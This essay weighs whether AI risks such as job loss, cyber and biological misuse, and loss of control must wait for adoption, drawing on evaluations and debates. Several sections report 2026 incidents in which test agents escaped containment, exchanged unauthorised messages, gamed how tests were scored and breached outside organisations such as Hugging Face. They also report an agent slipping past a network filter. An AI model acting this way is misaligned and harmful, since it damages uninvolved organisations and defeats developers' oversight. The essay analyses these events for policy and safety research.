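Job loss is the clearest case of a risk that depends on adoption. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain the usual economic account, in which the tasks that a technology takes over lose value in the labour market and the tasks that complement it gain value. Neither can happen on a large scale until firms hand over the tasks. A wave of layoffs had not begun by early 2026, with 2 per cent of AI-using firms reporting job cuts. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall in firms that built AI into their business functions. Once they allowed for this, they found no such link for use by individual workers. The finding is a correlation, and struggling firms may be keener to automate. If the link holds up, the number of firms that build AI into their operations, which is still low, would probably be a better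 early sign of layoffs than the number of workers who have used a chatbot.

Dependence on AI in critical services also requires adoption, but that adoption can be less extensive and need not raise productivity. A hospital depends on a model as soon as its staff would struggle without it, even if they treat no more patients than before. Dependence can also grow without anyone planning it. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53 per cent of employees used AI at work, but only 26 per cent had heard a clear plan for it from their organisation.

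A handful of companies supply the models, so one company's decision can affect everyone who depends on its models at once. The router that OpenAI withdrew from free users had been sending messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them, so its withdrawal also removed a safeguard. OpenAI responded that its newer standard model scored better on safety tests. Whether or not that made up for the loss, the change reached hundreds of millions of people without any of them adopting anything new. User counts are a better measure of this risk than productivity statistics, and they are the measure by which AI has spread fastest.

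Surveys of firms and workers cannot date misuse or loss of control, which may need only one user or one laboratory.

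## Whether misuse has to wait for adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that misuse can come before adoption. They wrote in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) and on society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it (resilience). They still disagree with their critics about whether defenders can keep up and what governments should do to help them.

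### The exchange with Derek Thompson

They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who admires their work. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agreed that the economy looks much as they predicted, with average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent and rising wages for radiologists. He also summarised their reassuring account of the history of weapons, in which guns led to better armour, computer viruses led to antivirus software, and the world survived. He then asked what would follow if they were wrong, noting that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

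According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields, starting with hacking and biology. He considers AI abnormal because some of its abilities surprise even its developers. He concludes that governments need extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies for what their customers might do, or bypasses the legislature. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want, though they don't rule such measures out.

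Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument is that nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, would not work for long. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it could be enforced only because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and they think rival states can match the best models within months. A government trying to stop a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then perhaps commercial access and the movement of researchers. In the 1990s the United States tried something similar with encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later loosened the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online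 banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience because it does not depend on a single barrier. One cheaper way to train models could defeat nonproliferation everywhere at once, whereas a hospital with good backups is safer regardless of who attacks it or how. They cite the early internet as a precedent. When malicious programs began to spread between computers and cause billions of dollars of damage, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and got better at issuing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these programs have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems. They concede that the transition was painful, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could take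 down leading websites.

Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities is a problem for both policies, because a regulator cannot ban an ability that nobody has noticed and a hospital cannot prepare for it. Both need someone to test a model before it is widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan accept such testing as a modest intervention that could give defenders more time, so they agree with Thompson more about the first few months after a dangerous model is built than about what should happen afterwards.

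### The attacker's timetable

The arithmetic that made faster research look unimportant for firms comes out differently for an attacker. The numbers are again invented. Suppose an advance takes 4 years of research, and attackers need half a year to make a usable tool from it. The first harm becomes possible after

4 + 0.5 = 4.5 years.

If research becomes four times faster, the total is

1 + 0.5 = 1.5 years,

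which is a cut of 67 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the firm in the earlier example. The attacker has hardly any other delay to dilute the gain.

Half a year is at least the right order of magnitude for the best-known real case. In September 2025, about seven months after first releasing Claude Code, Anthropic detected a group using it for espionage against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and said it believed the Chinese state had sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points in each operation. The attackers succeeded against a small number of their targets. People chose the targets, unlike in the 2026 breaches that AI agents committed without being asked.

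These figures come only from Anthropic, which published few technical details for others to check. The attackers were probably already skilled and well funded, so the case is good evidence that such a group can put a new product to harmful use within months, but not that AI had made amateurs dangerous. The attackers still had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

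Unreliability of this sort is less of an obstacle for attackers than for firms. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a booking system that completed 36 per cent of its flight bookings would be useless as a product, but an attacker who tries thirty organisations and gets into three may be satisfied. Failed attempts are still risky because they can alert defenders, and in this case Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts. It could do so only because the attackers were using a model that ran on Anthropic's computers.

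### What a simulated attack can show

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get in a cyberattack without human help. In its main simulation, a model has to complete a 32-step attack to take over a corporate network of about twenty machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

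AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether they are the start of a faster one.

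The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact rates. Leaving out any one earlier model shifts the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI has just six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how good they are. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what a determined user could get the model to do.

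The simulated network is easier to attack than a real company's. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it, and the designers made sure that a complete attack was possible. Nobody monitors the network, it has no defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, which describes a trial of such models in cyber defence, also cautions that a high benchmark score may not carry over to real use.

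This is little comfort to many organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. A small clinic that nobody monitors at night may differ much less from AISI's simulation than a large bank does.

A trial with human participants gives the sceptics better support. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND. The researchers gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 and let half of them use AI. AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole attack, and almost everyone failed the harder challenges with or without it. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18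 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical training. The models also refused requests from half of the participants who could use AI.

The participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out before the large improvements of April 2026. The trial also measured how much AI helps a person do the work, while AISI's simulation measures what AI does alone. A novice who can hand the whole job to an agent may need little of the skill the participants lacked. So the trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 had not turned novices into capable hackers, but weak evidence about the models available a year later.

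Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy to separate the two models. On a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting known flaws, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Still, GPT-5.5 was a strong model, and it was publicly available for two months without disaster. The public version's safeguards against misuse may have helped, and two months is short compared with the seven months between Claude Code's release and the espionage campaign.

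### Defences have to spread

Slow diffusion can raise the risk of misuse, because an attacker needs only one working tool, while a defence protects only the places that have adopted it. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, its maintainers have to write a fix, other companies have to include it in their products, and every hospital or council that runs those products has to install the update. This process faces all the obstacles to diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe for useful AI.

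Another invented example shows what faster research would do. Suppose attackers can use a new capability half a year after it appears, and defences take two years to reach most of the people who need them. Each capability then leaves society exposed for a year and a half. If a new one arrives every four years, society is safe for two and a half years between periods of exposure. If a new one arrives every year, the next threat comes before defences against the last are in place, so society is never fully protected. It faces an average of one and a half unanswered threats at a time, even though neither attackers nor defenders have slowed down.

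In the example, each capability needs its own defence, but resilience is attractive largely because some defences work against many threats. Backups, network logs and two-factor authentication help even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Once an organisation has these, a new capability may not make it any more vulnerable. But these defences also have to reach thousands of organisations first.

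Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is hard to achieve. It requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many smaller bodies to act, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of this because it offers so many opportunities to block a decision. Restricting a few AI companies requires far fewer people to act, which is why governments find it tempting. Their preferred policy thus depends on the institutions that they expect to adapt slowly. They answer that governing well is hard but unavoidable, since other dangerous technologies will follow AI. That is a good reason to start early, though it wouldn't speed up the work.

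### Giving defenders the capability first

Defenders can offset their slower timetable if they get the new capability before attackers do. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about fifty organisations access to Mythos Preview while the public had none. Within a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

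The results were much less impressive where volunteers maintain the software. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and by late May had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code went faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, commercially available model. Open-source projects had too few people to check reports and write fixes, so a model that was better at finding flaws only added to their backlog.

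Counting so early explains part of the shortfall in May, but the shortfall was similar after nearly five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Both figures are under 2 per cent, which makes the programme look worse than it was, because most of the findings were still awaiting human review and many will turn out to be minor or mistaken. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, also found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as serious, while maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent as serious. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the missing fixes and about Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

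Public records provide better evidence that the programme had an effect. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. It adds that the money may explain as much of the rise as the model does, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that people had already scanned with other AI tools.

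Project Glasswing gave the most help to large companies with security teams, which were already the best able to defend themselves. Anthropic widened access again on 6 October, when it introduced three levels of access to its most capable models for vetted security professionals, according to its main *Project Glasswing* page (2026). A small hospital would still depend on its suppliers to use that access and on its own staff to install the fixes they produce.

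### How long the head start lasts

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the observation that the best model of the moment keeps getting more expensive to build, while any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A government can track the few developers who can afford the largest training runs, but it can't track everyone with access to an ability that needs a giant data centre this year and only a gaming computer a couple of years later. If uranium had behaved like this, she writes, inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

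Toner would therefore use limited restrictions to lengthen the buffer, and use the extra time to strengthen defences. This is compatible with most of what Kapoor and Narayanan say. They also accept that restricting access may help briefly, and treat a delay of a few months as a reason to build resilience quickly.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the buffer for hacking by comparing two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the closed models that performed about as well. The open models came out 4 to 7 months later. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. AISI found that the two models' safeguards barely hindered its tests. One long attempt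 at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within weeks, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and it planned to publish the model's weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, gives a partial answer. It reports that Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, a little over three months after a model first did so. But it completed only 17 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 real flaws, Kimi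 K3 never achieved the most serious kind of result, which the leading models achieved about 20 times. Kimi K3 thus lagged by about three months on its best attempt, about five on its average, and longer on the hardest work.

It is hard to predict whether faster research would lengthen or shorten this lag. If the leading companies keep their best research models to themselves, they might pull further ahead. If their new methods leak out or others rediscover them, the cost of copying a given capability would fall sooner. Even if the lag stayed the same, defenders would have to prepare for a much larger change in the same number of months. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks the best models can manage grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 during a lag of 4 to 7 months. If that length doubled twice as fast, it would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 7.9 over the same lag.

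Toner accepts this limit on her proposal and thinks society's chances would be poor if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She still prefers adaptation to strict nonproliferation, because she would rather use a short buffer well than rely on a barrier that fails. The evidence on hacking supports her, since the buffer is already too short for a ban to rely on but long enough to fix a good deal of software. Faster research would still weaken the case for resilience, without strengthening the case for nonproliferation.

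### Biology has more steps that AI cannot shorten

Biological attacks would probably be slower to follow a new capability. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker would need materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, meaning skill that people pick up by practice and can't easily write down. Someone can follow a laboratory procedure word for word and still fail because they didn't notice that something looked wrong. People learn to notice by failing, and each failure can take days or weeks because living things don't grow faster when the advice is better. Suppliers can also refuse an order.

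The best test so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use AI and the internet, the other only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the other, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

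This counts against the fear that a chatbot could already guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. Early in 2025 OpenAI had said, in a document that Toner quotes, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That judgement came from OpenAI's biology evaluations, and Hong and colleagues found that success in the laboratory is harder to achieve. But their trial provides no evidence about the models of late 2026 or about experts. A trained biologist already has the tacit skill that the novices lacked, and might be missing only a piece of knowledge that a model could supply.

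Suppose, in the invented example, that an attacker needs another 3 years to acquire skill and materials. When research becomes four times faster, the total falls from 7.5 years to 4.5, a cut of 40 per cent, between the figures for the hacker and the firm. But the three-year delay mostly applies to the first attempt. A person who has already spent that time learning laboratory work can use the next model as soon as it comes out. The need for tacit skill can therefore postpone the danger considerably without slowing its growth afterwards.

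Defence is different in biology too, because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen. Vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks take years to build, and governments have to pay for them before knowing whether they will be needed. Screening orders for synthetic genetic material may be quicker, since the companies that sell it have to act, not every hospital in a country. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening partly because it works whether or not the attacker had help from AI. Governments can start on it without settling how fast AI research will go.

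### The election deepfakes

Sceptics can also cite AI-generated election misinformation, which appeared when expected but had little effect. In January 2024, at the start of a year of elections in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked false information, which it expected AI to amplify, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call imitating Joe Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the primary. Biden won easily, although his name was not on the ballot. Meta reported that during the year's major elections, AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms.

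In December 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which examines cases collected by the magazine WIRED. About half were not meant to deceive anyone. In most of the others, people could have produced much the same deception cheaply without AI, through misleading editing or a false caption on a real picture. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the problem lay more in the demand for false stories than in the supply.

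Seventy-eight known cases cannot rule out deceptions that nobody noticed, and the tools of 2024 were cruder than today's. But their explanation does not depend on how good the fakes are. Political liars had never been short of material. They needed an audience willing to believe them and a way to reach it, and a better image generator provides neither. Faster AI research would therefore probably change this risk much less than the risk from hacking, where attackers were short of skilled labour and models now supply some of it.

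## Whether loss of control has to wait for adoption

An AI system can get out of its developer's control before it has any customers, and without anyone intending harm. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot readily stop or reverse. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic acted against their developers' wishes when they broke into other organisations' computers. The dispute is about how close the agents came to doing something their developers could not readily stop or reverse, and whether faster research would bring that closer.

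### A failure that needs no customers

The critics start with the developer, which is the first to use its own best model and may never release it. AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the usual limits on diffusion are much weaker inside AI companies, because these companies are lightly regulated and their staff are expert users.

Automated research also requires access, because an agent that runs experiments has to execute code, start jobs on expensive machines and read the company's internal software. As a developer automates more of its research, it gives agents more of this access, and people can check a smaller share of what the agents do. Suppose staff can read 1,000 agent actions a day. If the agents take 2,000 actions a day, staff can read half of them. If that rises to 20,000, staff can read only one in twenty, so most of the agents'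 work goes unobserved even though nobody has decided to trust them more.

If an agent with that access does something its developer did not want, the harm can happen before any product is launched or bought. Making research four times faster shortened the invented timetable for firms by only 19 per cent. An accident at the developer does not depend on product development or adoption, so the same speed-up would shorten the time before it by the full 75 per cent. The accident could even happen during training, before the research is finished.

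AI Futures Project goes further and expects companies with superintelligent AI to use it against the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. It also expects governments and armed forces to adopt AI early, citing a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in American defence contracts with four AI companies. These figures show that powerful institutions use AI, but not that they let it decide anything important. The claim that harm can begin inside a developer is much better supported than the claim that it would spread to the control of governments, which depends on a step that Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

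### Who grants the power

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that greater capability does not by itself make a system more powerful, because people and institutions decide what it can access. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish locates the main disagreement in a diagram from the 2025 essay, which traces the path from capability to power and from power to loss of control. The critics treat the step from capability to power as more or less inevitable, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and rules can prevent it.

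Kapoor and Narayanan favour controls that fall between sealing a system off and having a person approve each of its decisions. They think constant approval would either become a formality or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer to audit a system before and during its use, and to monitor it so that a person can step in when it behaves unexpectedly. They also rely on least privilege, the security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. They expect this kind of supervision to take up a growing share of most people's jobs, and argue that it needs no technical breakthrough.

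Alignment, or training a model to have the right goals, plays a smaller part in their plan. They credit it with making language models good enough to sell, but they don't want safety to depend on it. Their example is phishing, where a filter on the victim's email can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. The example works well for misuse but less well for an agent inside an AI company, because a fraudster can't change the victim's filter, while a research agent may be helping to write the software that monitors it.

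The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the idea that AI can be controlled without a breakthrough is "deeply wrong". AI Futures Project is more accommodating. It agrees that control is important while AI is close to human level, and thinks that even mediocre control could provide extra time. But it doubts that control will keep working as systems improve, and compares the problem to espionage. Good passwords keep out most criminals but not a national intelligence service, and even intelligence services, which have excellent computer security, worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

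If AI Futures Project is right, the speed of research matters because it determines how long ordinary controls will be enough. Controls that would have been enough for four years at the old pace would be enough for only one if research became four times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the controls will improve too, since developers can use AI to monitor AI. Their essay predicts more innovation of this kind as AI spreads. But inside a developer, the controls would have to improve as fast as the research, and the people responsible for them can't fix a failure until they find out what went wrong.

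The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) listed their shared positions in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, so safety cannot rest on training alone, and that AI should not run critical systems autonomously. They also worry about a secret intelligence explosion, so Narayanan and Kapoor evidently do not think that what happens inside a developer is harmless by definition.

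Proponents of the normal-technology view and their critics disagree over whether a developer's internal use already gives an AI system enough power for loss of control to matter. The proponents expect organisations to hand over power slowly, which is reasonable for a hospital. But a company trying to automate its research before its rivals do has strong reasons to hand over access quickly, and outsiders can't see it doing so.

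How much power is "enough" depends on the harm. An agent needs only skill and a network connection to damage an outside organisation. To keep operating after its developer wants to stop it, it would need machines, money or helpers that the developer could not cut off. Internal use might easily give an agent what it needs for the first harm but not the second.

### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had entered its data-processing systems and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face learned whose agent it was only the following week, when OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

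The models had been taking an internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Olson (2026) reports in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that the test involved more than 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but they had begun to exchange messages on a shared board. The attack was apparently meant to help them with the test. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The model behind the attack was a research model that OpenAI had started training in May or June and did not intend to release to the public.

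Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models getting out of their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. The Stack reports that an OpenAI team noticed "disallowed internet access" a month before the attack and took no decisive action.

The damage was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached, among other things, five customer datasets, some internal credentials, a database and several code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, datasets or software packages, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Dubach cautions that the agents may still have had the access to alter them.

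Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some of them as far back as April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Another incident that year involved an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, so the organisations concerned were not all technology companies.

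In 122 test runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all of them in 10 of the runs. About 8 per cent of runs therefore included at least one, and if the runs were independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5 to 14 per cent. The count does not show how serious each action was, and a rate from one set of tests may not hold for ordinary research work. But even a constant rate would matter more as research is automated, because there would be more runs. If 8 per cent of a developer's runs went wrong in this way, its staff would have 80 to deal with each day at 1,000 runs a day, and 800 at 10,000 runs a day.

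### Warnings or security failures

Critics see these incidents as bearing out the argument from internal use. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face had no customers and was never meant to have any, yet it harmed a company uninvolved in the test. Caution by hospitals or insurers could not have delayed the attack. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended, and treats the episode as evidence that powerful systems are hard to contain.

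The sceptics blame the company for failing to secure its own tests. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites researchers who called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Recorded Future describes it as the first known case of a model apparently conducting a whole cyberattack independently, but finds that the model mostly used techniques that human attackers already use. WeLiveSecurity reports that OpenAI's own staff, in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, dispelled the idea that the attack had happened too quickly for anyone to stop. Both publishers belong to security companies, which benefit when customers believe that good security would have helped, but the facts support them in this case.

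Several writers object to how people describe the incident. Dwarkesh Patel's popular account described secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Olson complains that such language attributes feelings to the agents without evidence and distracts from the people who missed the warnings. OpenAI itself blamed extreme persistence, unauthorised communication and reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, fear that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour will end up helping OpenAI defend itself, when they should be examining how managers designed and ran the tests.

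They are right about responsibility, but the critics may still be right about the risk. The critics claimed that developers would give capable agents a lot of access and then fail to contain them, not that agents would escape through a perfect defence. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, considers the early panic misplaced because OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which were following a logical path to an outside server. An AI safety researcher could agree with all of this and be just as worried. Marcus (2026), who has long been sceptical of claims about AI, similarly quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth thinks Patel's language is dangerously misleading, but also that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that developers need to improve their testing and containment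 massively.

The computer scientist John Thickstun was more dismissive, telling Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI was advertising the power of its technology by calling it dangerous. He had some reason for suspicion, since OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 on grounds that later looked exaggerated. But he spoke in July, before the August reports showed that the company had ignored warnings. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries, which a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to want.

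Narayanan and Kapoor's main statement on AI risk in 2026, the reply to Thompson, came out in May, two months before the breach. The incident still fits their view that safety depends more on how organisations manage a system than on the system's goals. The techniques were familiar, so ordinary security could have stopped them. The victim detected the intrusion, and once OpenAI knew, it could act against agents that ran on its own computers.

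The incident fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of power less well, because nobody at Hugging Face granted OpenAI's agents any power. The agents gained it by using a capability, obtaining credentials that gave them access to more of Hugging Face's systems. How much they could gain this way depended on how well both companies had protected themselves, which is still an external limit of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But that limit weakens as models get better at finding security flaws, unless defenders find and fix the flaws first. Capability and power are therefore harder to separate for a system with strong hacking skills than for one that designs drugs.

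The incident also shows how much control depends on someone paying attention. Dubach reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July. At thirty seconds each, one person would need about eighteen working days to read them, so developers need software to pick out the few that people should look at. But OpenAI's staff had noticed a problem weeks earlier and nobody stopped the evaluation, so better monitoring software would not have helped unless people had acted on what they saw.

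OpenAI's technical report sets out a four-part repair plan: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. All but alignment are the sort of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. OpenAI evidently does not think these three are enough without alignment, although a company that has just been embarrassed has every reason to promise every available remedy.

Both developers also slowed down. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic wrote in an August post on its security that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses support the sceptics' case, since they show that a developer can stop when something goes wrong. But containment later failed again. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run at OpenAI got past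 a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded more quickly this time, stopping the run itself without a victim having to raise the alarm.

So harm before release is possible, and it has happened at two leading developers within a few months. None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. For that, an agent would have had to keep operating after its developer tried to shut it down, probably using computers and money the developer did not control, and avoid being traced for long enough to establish itself. The 2026 agents showed skills that would help with some of this, but they did not come close. They persisted in trying to pass a test, not in trying to keep themselves running, and an agent that stops when it gets a good score needs little control afterwards.

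But one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments looks weaker. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements ruled out an impact. AI Futures Project replies that people unsure whether a danger is real should not act as if they were sure it isn't, and recalls that some commentators dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions.

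The incidents are the sort of observation that Narayanan and Kapoor said could settle the matter. One assumption behind the fear of catastrophe was that capable systems, given a narrow goal, would do harmful things nobody had asked for in order to reach it. Before 2026 the evidence for this came mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests. Now there are real victims, so further measurement has made this part of the worry less speculative, whereas it weakened the worry about the asteroid YR4. The incidents still do not establish that catastrophe is likely.

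### Two predictions about the limits of AI

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If AI did outperform them at either, people might find it harder to limit its power. A system that was far better at persuasion could talk an employee into giving it access that the company meant to withhold, and one that was far better at forecasting could anticipate what its overseers would do.

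Both predictions rest on their view that trained people are already close to the best possible performance at these tasks. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan distinguishes tasks such as chess, where people are limited by how much they can compute, from tasks where the limit is intrinsic or depends on knowledge nobody has yet. He and Kapoor summarise their thesis there as "most tasks aren't like chess".

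AI Futures Project accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the best humans should mark the limit. It points out that the best humans keep getting better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring the accuracy of forecasts in the 1980s and later identified amateurs, known as superforecasters, who outperformed the previous best. Teams and methods for combining forecasts then did better still. Anyone who had said at one of these stages that the limit had been reached would have been wrong.

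At first the evidence on forecasting favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. *ForecastBench* (2024) tests AI systems on 1,000 automatically generated questions about events that have not yet happened, so no system can have seen the answers in training. In its first results, expert human forecasters outperformed the best language model. The gap then narrowed. In the summer of 2025 an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament. An AI system has since won the cup for the first time.

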